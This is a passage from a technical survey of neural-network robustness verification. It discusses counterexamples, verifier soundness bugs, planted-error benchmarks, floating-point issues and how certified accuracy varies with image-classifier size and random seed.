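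A complete verifier can split the problem at the points where the neurons switch on. The margin is a straight line on each of the four pieces, so its lowest value is at the end of a piece, and the verifier finds the error at 0.80. Complete verifiers often run a fast attack such as PGD first and begin the slower search only if the attack fails.

### Which changes and classes cause errors

Counterexamples can show which kind of change is most dangerous to a network. In the Airbus study, they showed that it was noise. Failed proofs are weaker evidence for this comparison because the verifier's bounds may be looser for one kind of change than for another.

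The wrong labels also show which classes the network can confuse, but a verifier usually stops at the first counterexample. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues describe a handwritten 7 for which α,β-CROWN found an altered version that the network labelled 1. When they told the verifier to accept both 1 and 7, it found another altered version, labelled 8. A complete list of possible confusions therefore requires a separate query for each wrong class, or nine queries per digit. Bosman and colleagues found that the same digit could get different wrong labels from different networks, so the list applies to only one network.

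### How far each image is from an error

Bosman and colleagues estimated each image's critical ε, the largest ℓ∞ radius at which the correct label provably holds. They used the first 100 training images and first 100 test images from MNIST, and 12 fully connected networks with ordinary training. After excluding the images that each network misclassified, they had 2,301 image-network pairs.

For each pair, they ran a binary search over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. If a complete verifier proved that the label held at 0.003 and found a counterexample at 0.005, they recorded 0.003. They ran two queries at a time, with a limit of one hour each. On the training images, a search took about 12 queries and nearly two hours on average. Time-outs and other failures left a gap wider than 0.002 between the last proof and the first counterexample for only 61 of the 2,301 pairs.

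In these results, which of two networks is more robust depends on the chosen ε. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and the other on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on only 49%, and the second on 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Such a distribution is symmetrical in ratios around the median. For example, if the median is 0.03 and 16% of images have values below 0.02 (the median divided by 1.5), then another 16% have values above 0.045 (the median times 1.5). Most images are bunched at small values, while a few tolerate much larger changes.

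If this pattern were reliable, researchers could estimate a network's robustness at many radii from a small sample of images, but the evidence is limited. The statistical test used at most 100 images per network and only failed to rule out a log-normal shape, so other skewed distributions might also fit. Most fully connected MNIST networks with adversarial training failed the test.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in critical ε between training and test images, so training on an image did not noticeably protect it. A digit that was easy to disturb in one network was often easy to disturb in another, but there were many exceptions. When they ranked the images by critical ε in each network, the average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

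The method worked poorly on harder datasets. For one CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could not settle a single radius for 30% of the test images, and that share rose to 62% after adversarial training with PGD. For convolutional networks that classify traffic signs, time-outs or memory failures widened the gap for at least 85% of the images. The detailed distributions are therefore reliable mainly for small MNIST networks.

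### Whether a counterexample is a real fault

A counterexample violates the formal requirement, but a person might not call it an error. Afzal and colleagues show an altered handwritten 0 that a network labelled 6. The digit resembles both, so they argue that an expert could accept either answer. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's label for the altered image.

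The paper looked for false positives among the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. Checking thousands of images by hand was impractical, so it used the predictions of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label counted as acceptable if about 30% of these classifiers predicted it. Across the networks, this method marks 5.7% of the MNIST counterexamples and 3.4% of the CIFAR-10 ones as false positives. The paper's own headline figures, 6.9% and 1.95%, each come from a single network.

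Afzal and colleagues then checked the votes by hand for one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network, both with ε = 0.03. For MNIST, the vote was wrong about 57 of 695 counterexamples. After correction, 79 of the 695 were false positives, or 11.4% (the paper prints 12.86%, which does not match its counts). For CIFAR-10, 35 of 615 were false positives, or 5.7%. So roughly nine in ten counterexamples were genuine errors, even among handwritten digits, which are often ambiguous.

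To fix this, they accept any label that the voting classifiers give the original image, so the verifier searches only for altered versions with some other label. On the MNIST network they had checked by hand, this reduced false positives to 3.2% of the counterexamples. But the share of all MNIST cases that α,β-CROWN could prove robust rose only from 28.5% to 29.7%, so ambiguous digits explain only a small part of the low figures.

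The label must stay the same across a perturbation set, so the set should be redefined if it includes changes so large that the image deserves a different label. A 6 turned by 180° looks like a 9, and a photograph darkened far enough is completely black. Accepting both 6 and 9 for every image in the set would be a poor solution, because the network could then call an upright 6 a 9 and still pass.

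A smaller perturbation set would probably not help with the ambiguous digits. With ε = 0.03, no pixel changes by more than 3% of its full range, so a digit that looks like a 6 after the change almost certainly looked like one before. The problem is giving an ambiguous image a single correct label. It makes more sense to accept several labels or leave the image out of the test.

### What retraining can repair

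One response to a counterexample is to add it to the training data with the correct label and retrain the network. According to Bosman and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested this in 2014, and Madry and colleagues later found that networks tend to overfit to the added examples. The network can learn the right answer for one altered image and still fail on another version that differs by a fraction of a pixel value. Adversarial training therefore keeps generating new altered images as the network changes.

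Adversarial training can improve robustness on many images at once. Bosman and colleagues applied it to two of their fully connected MNIST networks, using either PGD or the fast gradient sign method. The average critical ε rose in every case, with gains across the whole range of images, not just the most fragile ones.

The effect on standard accuracy varied. One network's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.8% with the fast gradient sign method but fell to 78.2% with PGD, which used larger changes in training. Proofs also became harder. For the other network, 59 times as many queries timed out after PGD training, and 69 times as many after training with the fast gradient sign method.

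Training on new examples can also undo earlier repairs. In an experiment described below, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (*SoundnessBench*, 2024) found that training on each new set of altered inputs often made the network fail on earlier ones. They solved this by training on the altered inputs from the latest 300 passes through the data together. Their networks also had to keep certain deliberate errors, which probably made the conflict worse than in ordinary training.

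Retraining against one kind of change may not help much against another. In the DeepG study, adversarial training against pixel noise helped much less against translation than training on shifted digits did. Retraining also changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply and the verifier has to verify every image again, including those that were already robust.

### Planted counterexamples

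A verifier can have bugs even if the mathematics behind it is correct. Competitions cannot catch all of them, because a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

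Zhou and colleagues addressed this by training networks to make known errors. For each chosen input, they picked a point near the edge of its perturbation set and trained the network to give that point the wrong label. At the same time, they used adversarial training to make the network answer correctly everywhere else that PGD searched. They aimed for the wrong class to win by only a small margin, because attacks found large errors more easily.

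The networks are small, with 10 to 75 inputs, two classes and randomly generated data, so that verifiers have a realistic chance of reaching a decision. After training, Zhou and colleagues ran AutoAttack, as well as PGD from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each. They kept only the planted counterexamples for which both attacks failed, which left 206 cases across 25 of the 26 networks. They mixed these with ordinary cases so that developers could not assume every case had a counterexample.

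Any proof for one of the 206 cases must be false. The table gives the number of false proofs from each verifier, calculated from the published percentages.

| Verifier | Cases on supported networks | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 |
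| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all involved average pooling, a layer that averages the values inside a small window as it slides over the image. Both verifiers compute bounds with the same software library, auto_LiRPA. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so that neighbouring windows never overlapped or left gaps. When the window moved by a different distance, the library produced wrong bounds without warning. The developers have since fixed the error. Two verifiers that share a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

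Marabou's false proofs involved vision transformers and a network that uses the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. Its developers suspected that the connection to the Gurobi solver was at fault but did not find the exact cause. The 2024 version does not support the transformers, so the absence of false proofs in its results does not show that the developers fixed the problem for those networks.

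The planted cases also confirm that a failed search is weak evidence that no counterexample exists. The verifiers found few of the planted counterexamples, even though the networks are tiny. Kaulen and colleagues describe a version of the benchmark in the 2025 competition in which every case has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug.

### Cases known to be robust

The opposite test uses networks that are robust by construction. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, describe several ways to build them. One puts a layer in front of an arbitrary network that computes, for each input x,

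t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b).

This equals t whenever x is between a and b. If the whole perturbation set lies between a and b, the rest of the network always receives the same values, so its answer cannot change, no matter how large that part of the network is.

Another construction subtracts one neuron from a second neuron that has the same input plus a larger constant, as in ReLU(s + 2) − ReLU(s + 1). The difference is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the two neurons separately ignores their shared input and may compute a negative lower bound. With many such pairs, the case is hard for the verifier even though a person can prove it easily.

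Troxell and colleagues also used mixed-integer programming to find the exact radius at which some networks fail, then set ε just below it. They tested five verifiers on 225 robust cases, with ten minutes for each.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly called non-robust | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
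| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight wrong answers to rounding tolerances. Some occurred when ε was 99.9% of the exact radius. Errors of this kind understate a network's robustness but do not certify an unsafe network. For 22 of the 225 cases, the "robust" label rests on a numerical search from 50 starting points, which could in principle have missed a counterexample.

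Testing only robust cases cannot reveal false proofs, since a program that always returned "robust" would get them all right. Troxell and colleagues therefore also tested networks with ε just above the exact radius, and found a serious bug in a popular verifier that they do not name. To prove that an image stays "cat", a verifier must check that "dog" cannot win and that "truck" cannot win. One routine in this verifier apparently kept only the last of these results. If "dog" could win but "truck" could not, it reported the image as robust. The developers corrected the routine.

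Verifiers can also check themselves for bugs while they run. ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within the bounds it computed. A value outside the bounds proves there is a bug, but sampling can miss bugs. Some other verifiers write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check, though Zhou and colleagues note that each such method works only for the verifier it was built for.

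### Rounding in the deployed network

A correct proof may not apply to the deployed network. Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. So (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. Hardware that runs operations in parallel may change their order from one run to the next.

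Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the exact network but unsound for the deployed one. They tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to expose this difference, and every verifier was vulnerable. Because the networks were designed this way, the test does not measure how often ordinary classifiers are affected. However, a certificate for a network from an untrusted source may not hold on the user's hardware.

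Even if the verifier used more precise arithmetic, its proof would still be about the exact network rather than the deployed one. A proof about the deployed system has to account for its number format and every order of operations it might use. If the network's rounding errors have a known limit, the verifier could require the smallest margin to exceed that limit instead of zero. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and makes rounding errors easier to limit.

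### A machine-checked certifier

We can also prevent programming mistakes by proving that the verifier's code is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* does this for a method based on Lipschitz constants. The method computes a number L that limits how fast the difference between two class scores can change. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 2.1 and L is 5. A change of ℓ2 length 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so "dog" cannot overtake "cat". The image is robust if the same holds for every other class.

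If the computed L is too small, the certificates can be false. A certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021 estimated L with a method that approaches the true value from below, and its code also contained a bug. The 2025 study rescaled the weights of an ordinary MNIST network in a way that barely affected the true Lipschitz constants. The 2021 certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy for changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.58, but an attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images. A separate bug made the program certify any image whose class scores were all equal, although the margin there is zero.

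The new certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a mathematical specification. It computes an upper bound on L and gradually tightens it, so stopping early gives a looser bound but never a false certificate. It calculates with exact fractions. The correctness proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. Fashion MNIST, in the table below, is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

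| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to compute L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The certifier computes L once for each network and then takes about 8 milliseconds per image. Although it is stricter than the earlier program, its certified accuracy on the same networks is at most 0.22 percentage points lower.

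The restriction to simple networks matters much more. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without the added constants b, and the networks in the table were specially trained to keep L small. The CIFAR-10 network has just 1,536 hidden neurons. More advanced networks reach a certified accuracy of 78.1% at the same radius, but nobody has formally verified the code of their certifiers. The Dafny specification also describes the classifier in exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed network could still invalidate a certificate.

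## Standard and robust accuracy measured across model sizes

As ordinarily trained networks grow, their standard accuracy usually rises, and in several experiments their accuracy under attack rises too. Their certified accuracy tends to rise at first and then drop, sometimes to zero. Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so for the larger networks these measurements often cannot show whether it is rising or falling.

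### Comparing a smaller and a larger network

The earlier example network labelled 920 of 1,000 test images correctly. Suppose a larger network trained on the same data labels 950 correctly. A verifier proves robustness for 300 of these, an attack finds counterexamples for 350, and the remaining 300 are undecided.

| Measure | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 92% | 95% |
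| Attacked accuracy | 57% | 60% |
| Certified accuracy | 40% | 30% |
| Undecided images | 17% | 30% |

The attack found counterexamples for 350 images in each network, so the larger network's lower certified accuracy does not by itself show that it is more fragile. The larger network labels 30 more images correctly but has 100 fewer proofs, which leaves 130 more images undecided.

Robust accuracy is between 40% and 57% for the smaller network and between 30% and 60% for the larger one. It could therefore have fallen by as much as 27 percentage points from the smaller network to the larger, or risen by as much as 20. To show a fall, we would need counterexamples for more than 550 of the 950 images, which would bring the larger network's attacked accuracy below 40%, the smaller network's certified accuracy. To show a rise, we would need more than 570 proofs for the larger network.

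### Seven architectures and 17 verifiers

For their survey *SoK*, Li and colleagues ran 17 verifiers on seven architectures, with separate networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each architecture in five ways: one ordinary, two adversarial and two certified. The survey reports results for only some of the networks trained for robustness. The results for ordinary training are in its online companion, *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*.

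Each verifier had 60 seconds for each of 100 test images, and a timeout counted as a failure to prove robustness. A longer limit was impractical because the benchmark already took about two and a half months to run. Li and colleagues used a 100-step PGD attack to get the upper bound on robust accuracy.

The table shows their results for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 0.5/255. Each network's certified figure comes from the verifier that proved the most images robust.

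| Type of network | Neurons | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 50 | 62,000 | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 310 | 329,000 | 47% | 43% | 43% |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 6,254 | 215,000 | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| Fully connected, 8 layers | 7,178 | 9.5 million | 54% | 53% | 51% |
| Convolutional, 6 layers | 31,242 | 1.1 million | 68% | 61% | 52% |
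| Convolutional, 7 layers | 62,474 | 2.5 million | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | 229,898 | 17.2 million | 85% | 76% | 3% |

For the three networks with the fewest neurons, proofs and attacks account for every image, so we know robust accuracy on this sample exactly. It rises with the number of neurons, from 40% to 43% to 51%.

Robust accuracy falls between the networks with 31,242 and 62,474 neurons. The smaller network is proven robust on 52% of the images, while the larger one withstands the attack on only 49%. Standard accuracy also falls, from 68% to 54%. Under attack, both networks keep the right label on about 90% of the images they classify correctly without an attack. The larger network therefore starts with fewer correct answers, and there is little sign that those answers are easier to overturn.

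The largest network has by far the lowest certified accuracy in the table (3%) and the highest attacked accuracy (76%), so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures.

The perturbation set in these tests is extremely small. The smallest change to a pixel value in an 8-bit image is 1/255, so a certificate at ε = 0.5/255 covers no 8-bit image other than the original. The results are still useful for comparing networks.

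The pattern is similar on MNIST with ε = 0.02. From the smallest network to the largest, standard accuracy rises from 89% to 100% and attacked accuracy from 80% to 97%. Certified accuracy reaches 90% for the network with 24,042 neurons, then drops to 5% for the one with 48,074 and to zero for the largest. Certified accuracy is also zero for the eight-layer fully connected network, which has only 7,178 neurons, so neuron count alone does not determine when proofs fail.

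### The verifier determines where certified accuracy collapses

Li and colleagues' results also show how much a size comparison depends on the verifier. The next table gives certified accuracy for the same CIFAR-10 networks, labeled by number of neurons. Fast-Lin is an older linear relaxation that always bounds the ReLU above and below with parallel lines.

| Verifier | 50 | 310 | 6,254 | 7,178 | 31,242 | 62,474 | 229,898 |
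|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed-integer program | 40% | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN | 40% | 43% | 51% | 51% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast-Lin | 40% | 42% | 51% | 49% | 49% | 45% | 0% |

For the same networks, certified accuracy collapses at 310 neurons when measured with interval bounds alone, but holds up beyond 62,000 when measured with Fast-Lin.

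A zero in this table means either that the bounds were too loose or that the method ran out of time. Interval bounds took about 0.01 seconds per image even on the largest network, so looseness explains their zeros. The mixed-integer program ran out of time. It averaged 0.93 seconds per image on the network with 50 neurons and 10.7 seconds on the one with 310, and it reached the 60-second limit on the one with 7,178.

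Running out of memory may be a third cause of CROWN's zeros. Its bounds are usually tighter than Fast-Lin's, yet it proved nothing for the network with 62,474 neurons, where Fast-Lin proved 45%. CROWN's average time jumped from 0.32 seconds to the full 60 when the number of neurons doubled. Doubling a network should not slow this method almost 200-fold, so the program probably ran out of memory. If so, the drop from 52% to 0% was due more to the computer and the software than to the network.

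Li and colleagues conclude that complete verifiers are the best choice for small networks and linear relaxation for larger ones, though its bounds remain far below the estimates from attacks. The 17 verifiers do not include α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the annual competition. With that tool and a longer time limit, certified accuracy would probably not collapse until networks were larger. The collapse also depends on training. After certified training, interval bounds proved 28% of images robust for the largest architecture, at a radius 16 times as large.

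### Accuracy at one radius and distance to an error

Li and colleagues also measured how large a change the attack needed to cause an error, averaged over images. On CIFAR-10, this was 5.7/255 for the smallest network and 1.8/255 for the largest. The largest network still had the highest attacked accuracy at 0.5/255.

These results are compatible because a large network can classify many more images correctly, most of them with enough margin to withstand a tiny change but not a moderate one. A small network may classify fewer images correctly but withstand larger changes to them. If we increased ε, the small network's accuracy under attack could overtake the large network's. The benchmark has no attack results for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks at a larger fixed radius, so it does not show whether this happens or at what radius.

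On MNIST, by contrast, the average distance rose from 0.057 for the smallest network to 0.103 for the largest, so larger networks were not always more fragile.

Neither trend isolates the effect of size, because the architectures differ in type and depth as well as in number of neurons. Li and colleagues trained only one ordinary network per architecture and dataset and tested it on only 100 images, so gaps of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

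### Attacks on ImageNet networks

Attacks can be run on much larger networks than proofs can. In 2018, researchers compared 18 ImageNet networks from seven families. They used 1,000 images and, for each network, left out the ones it misclassified. For each remaining image, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network give it a randomly chosen wrong label.

The more accurate networks tended to be easier to fool. Among the six with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the ℓ∞ distance to an error was linear in the logarithm of the error rate. The distance dropped by about 0.02, roughly 60% of AlexNet's distance, each time the error rate halved. This relationship cannot hold far beyond the networks used to fit it, because it would predict a negative distance for a network with a quarter of AlexNet's error rate.

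Model size was a much poorer guide to robustness. AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, was the hardest to fool, while a version of MobileNet with 1.5 million was among the easiest. Networks from the same family had similar distances despite their different sizes. In the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks withstood slightly larger ℓ∞ changes.

The researchers concluded that architecture matters more than size. This fits their results, but newer families differed from older ones in many ways, including the resolution of their input images, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference made the accurate networks easier to fool. The slight improvement with depth is more relevant to the effect of size, because it comes from comparing networks of similar design.

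### Making small networks wider

Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, came closer to varying size alone. The experiment used 26 small convolutional networks in five families, with between about 10,000 and a million parameters. Networks in the same family had the same layers and differed only in width, meaning the number of filters (small sets of weights that slide over the image) and of neurons in the fully connected layer. Borji trained each network five times on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, using ordinary training, and averaged the results.

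Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and under 20-step PGD generally rose with the number of parameters and then levelled off, though some larger networks did worse than smaller ones.

The main charts plot the average of standard and attacked accuracy, which can rise even when robustness falls. If standard accuracy rose from 60% to 80% while attacked accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, the average would rise from 50% to 55%. Borji therefore also divided each network's accuracies by its standard accuracy. In those charts, a rise means the network keeps a larger share of its correct answers under attack. The trend was weaker but still present, so better standard accuracy does not explain all of the improvement.

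These robust accuracies are only upper bounds, because Borji used a 20-step attack rather than a verifier. The attack may also miss more counterexamples in wider networks than in narrower ones.

### Why attack success on 36 models does not measure the worst case

Larger models were also more robust in a much bigger comparison. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies once they are altered. This rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images.

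The alterations fell into six categories:

- random perturbations
- two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture
- added objects
- common corruptions such as noise and blur
- artistic renditions of the same kinds of object

Many of these changes are easy to see. Six people who classified pictures covered by one of the strongest masks were still right more than 93% of the time, so the correct answer remained reasonable despite the masks.

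Zimmerli and colleagues used black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the model's weights or compute how each pixel affects its scores. Worst-case attacks such as PGD rely on this information. A model can do well on all six categories and still have a counterexample close to every image, just as a network can withstand heavy random noise but fail under tiny adversarial changes.

The study also did not limit the size of a change, so it has no defined perturbation set. Without one, an attack success rate of 20% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy. The results are more like the average performance on corrupted images that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured.

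Even for these changes, size alone may not explain the 13.4 points. Larger models tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), and the models also differed in architecture and training method. DINOv2-G, a large model trained without labels on carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data had slightly higher rates. Within model families, however, Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger versions were often harder to fool, which supports the view that size itself helps against this kind of change.

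### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed determines the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

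| ε | Average certified accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Standard accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points across seeds. Certified accuracy at ε = 0.007 varied about 500 times as much, and the gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points.

Part of this contrast comes from the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, so the standard accuracies were bound to be close. Some seeds may also have needed longer training than others, which could affect certified accuracy.

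The choice of ε also makes the differences between seeds look larger. Average certified accuracy drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in ε, so a gap of this size can appear at ε = 0.007 if one seed's images lose their proofs at a radius about 0.001 smaller than another's. The seeds may differ by only around 15% in the radius they can certify, even though their certified accuracies at ε = 0.007 differ widely.

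Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the Martian surface. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε. This was much lower than on MNIST but still much higher than the standard deviation of standard accuracy, which was 0.198 points.

Each seed's proof count on the first 50 images was also compared with its count on the other 50, to check whether the same seeds did better on both. On MNIST they did, with a correlation of at least 0.966. On the Mars pictures, the correlation was as low as 0.311, though chance could account for some of this weakness because each half had only 50 images. The MNIST correlation is more informative because it shows that different seeds produced networks with real differences in certified accuracy.

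The experiment counts only proofs of robustness, so it does not show how much robust accuracy varied. Measuring accuracy under attack for each seed would help to settle this.

Le and Cao compared their results with 11 papers that report improvements in certified accuracy without confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, less than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. This is a good reason to ask for repeated runs, but it doesn't prove the improvements were due to chance, because many of the papers propose special training methods, and certified accuracy may vary less between seeds under those methods than under ordinary training.

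If two networks of different sizes are trained with independent seeds, and the certified accuracy of each has a standard deviation of s points, the difference in their certified accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.4s. When s is 28.9, that is 41 points, so the fall from 40% to 30% in the two-network example could easily come from the seeds alone.

Training several networks of each size and comparing the averages reduces this uncertainty. For a difference of d points to equal two standard errors, we need about

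n = 8s²/d²

networks of each size. Detecting a ten-point difference would take 67 networks per size with s = 28.9, and 12 with s = 11.8, the highest value for the Mars pictures. Le and Cao tested only one architecture and leave other sizes to future work, so we do not know whether larger networks vary more or less.

### What a fair comparison needs

The experiments so far meet different parts of what a fair comparison requires.

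| Experiment | What differed between networks | Training runs per network | Worst-case attack | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Size, type and depth | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 18 ImageNet networks, 2018 | Size, type and input resolution | 1 | Yes | No |
| Borji | Width, within each family | 5 | Yes | No |
| Zimmerli and colleagues | Size, type, training method and data | 1 | No | No |
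| Le and Cao | Random seed | 10 | No | Yes |

To isolate the effect of size, researchers could double the width of every layer in one architecture without changing the number or type of layers. They should report both neurons and parameters, since a network can be larger by one measure and smaller by the other. The eight-layer network in Li and colleagues' benchmark has nearly four times as many parameters as the convolutional network with 62,474 neurons, but only about a ninth as many neurons.

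The networks also need the same training data and method, but not necessarily identical settings, because a learning rate that suits a small network may suit a large one badly. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) describes this problem in research on certified training, where papers use different training schedules and verifiers and often tune their settings poorly. Giving every size the same amount of tuning is fairer than choosing settings that work well for only one.

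Researchers must also decide when to stop training. If they stop every network at the same standard accuracy, they can test whether size affects robust accuracy when standard accuracy is equal. If they train each network until its standard accuracy stops improving, they can test how robust accuracy changes when people use larger networks to get better results. Robust accuracy could fall with size in one comparison and rise in the other.

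The comparison should use the same test images and perturbation sets for every network, at several values of ε. Testing at only one value can miss a reversal like the one the CIFAR-10 distances suggest, in which the larger network does better against tiny changes but worse against moderate ones.

Comparisons across model sizes should also use the same verifier, hardware and time limit. Even then, an equal time limit favours small networks, because each bound takes longer to compute on a large network, so the verifier can split fewer cases. Testing more than one limit helps to reveal this effect. If raising the limit from a minute to an hour yields many more proofs for the larger network, the short limit accounted for part of its low certified accuracy.

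Researchers need robustness proofs and a strong attack for every network, and training runs from several seeds for every model size. They can establish a fall in robust accuracy if the larger networks' average accuracy under attack is below the smaller networks' average certified accuracy by more than the variation between seeds and test images can explain.

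## Why larger networks are harder to prove robust

One explanation for the fall in certified accuracy is that proofs get weaker as networks grow, even if the networks stay just as robust. The argument has five steps:

1. Each layer can add error to the verifier's bounds, so deeper networks tend to have looser bounds.
2. Wider and deeper networks usually have more unstable neurons.
3. The verifier may have to split each unstable neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case.
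4. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the verifier runs out of time.
5. Only proofs count towards certified accuracy, so every undecided image lowers it.

The last step is true by definition. The others depend on the network and the verifier.

### How bounds widen from layer to layer

Take a network in which every layer rotates a pair of values by 45°:

y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

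Rotation preserves length, so no layer magnifies a change. Ten rotations of 45° make 450°, which is the same as 90°, so the final outputs are −x₂ and x₁. If each input can move by up to 0.01, each output can also move by at most 0.01.

With interval bounds, the half-width of each interval grows by a factor of 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2 per layer. After ten layers it is 0.01 × (√2)¹⁰ = 0.32, which is 32 times too wide. After twenty layers it would be 1,024 times too wide.

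The intervals after the first layer are correct, because y₁ and y₂ can each move by 0.014. But they can't both move that far at once, and the second layer's bounds assume that they can. In general, interval bounds drop the minus signs from each layer's weights before multiplying the layers together, so opposite effects add up instead of cancelling.

Linear relaxation is exact for these ten layers because it multiplies the weights with their signs, and the product is a single 90° rotation. It would still be exact if we added ReLUs that are always on, so all the error it introduces comes from unstable ReLUs.

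That error can also build up with depth. Suppose a neuron's input actually ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. The neuron is always on, so the verifier could treat it exactly. But if errors in earlier layers widen the computed range to between −0.1 and 0.7, the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable, and the upper line rises as much as 0.0875 above the ReLU. This loosens the bounds on the next layer, where more neurons may then appear unstable.

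### Unstable neurons and time limits

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii that researchers usually study. The share depends on the training and the radius, but at 1%, the convolutional network with 6,254 neurons in Li and colleagues' benchmark would have about 63 unstable neurons, and the largest network, with 229,898, would have about 2,300. Those neurons could be on or off in about 9 billion billion combinations in the first network, and in the second the number of combinations has nearly 700 digits.

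Branch and bound settles most combinations in groups, so it doesn't have to check each one separately. But each bound takes longer to compute on a larger network, so the verifier can check fewer combinations in the same time. If one bound takes 0.01 seconds, a verifier can compute 15,000 bounds in 150 seconds, enough to cover every on/off combination of 13 neurons. If each bound takes ten times as long, it can cover every combination of only ten. Depth especially slows linear relaxation, because the verifier works backwards through all the earlier layers to bound each new one. Doubling the number of layers therefore takes about four times the work.

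Verification can run out of time even on a small network. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues ran a mixed-integer program on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With a limit of one hour per image, the program left 3.3% of the test images undecided at ε = 0.02, 28.2% at ε = 0.03 and 40.7% at ε = 0.05. The network was the same each time, but a larger perturbation set makes more of its neurons unstable.

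Training also affects how many images the program can decide. At ε = 0.1, the program left 18.1% of images undecided for an adversarially trained network of the same shape, and none for one with certified training. The number of neurons therefore sets only an upper limit on how many are unstable.

### The convex relaxation barrier

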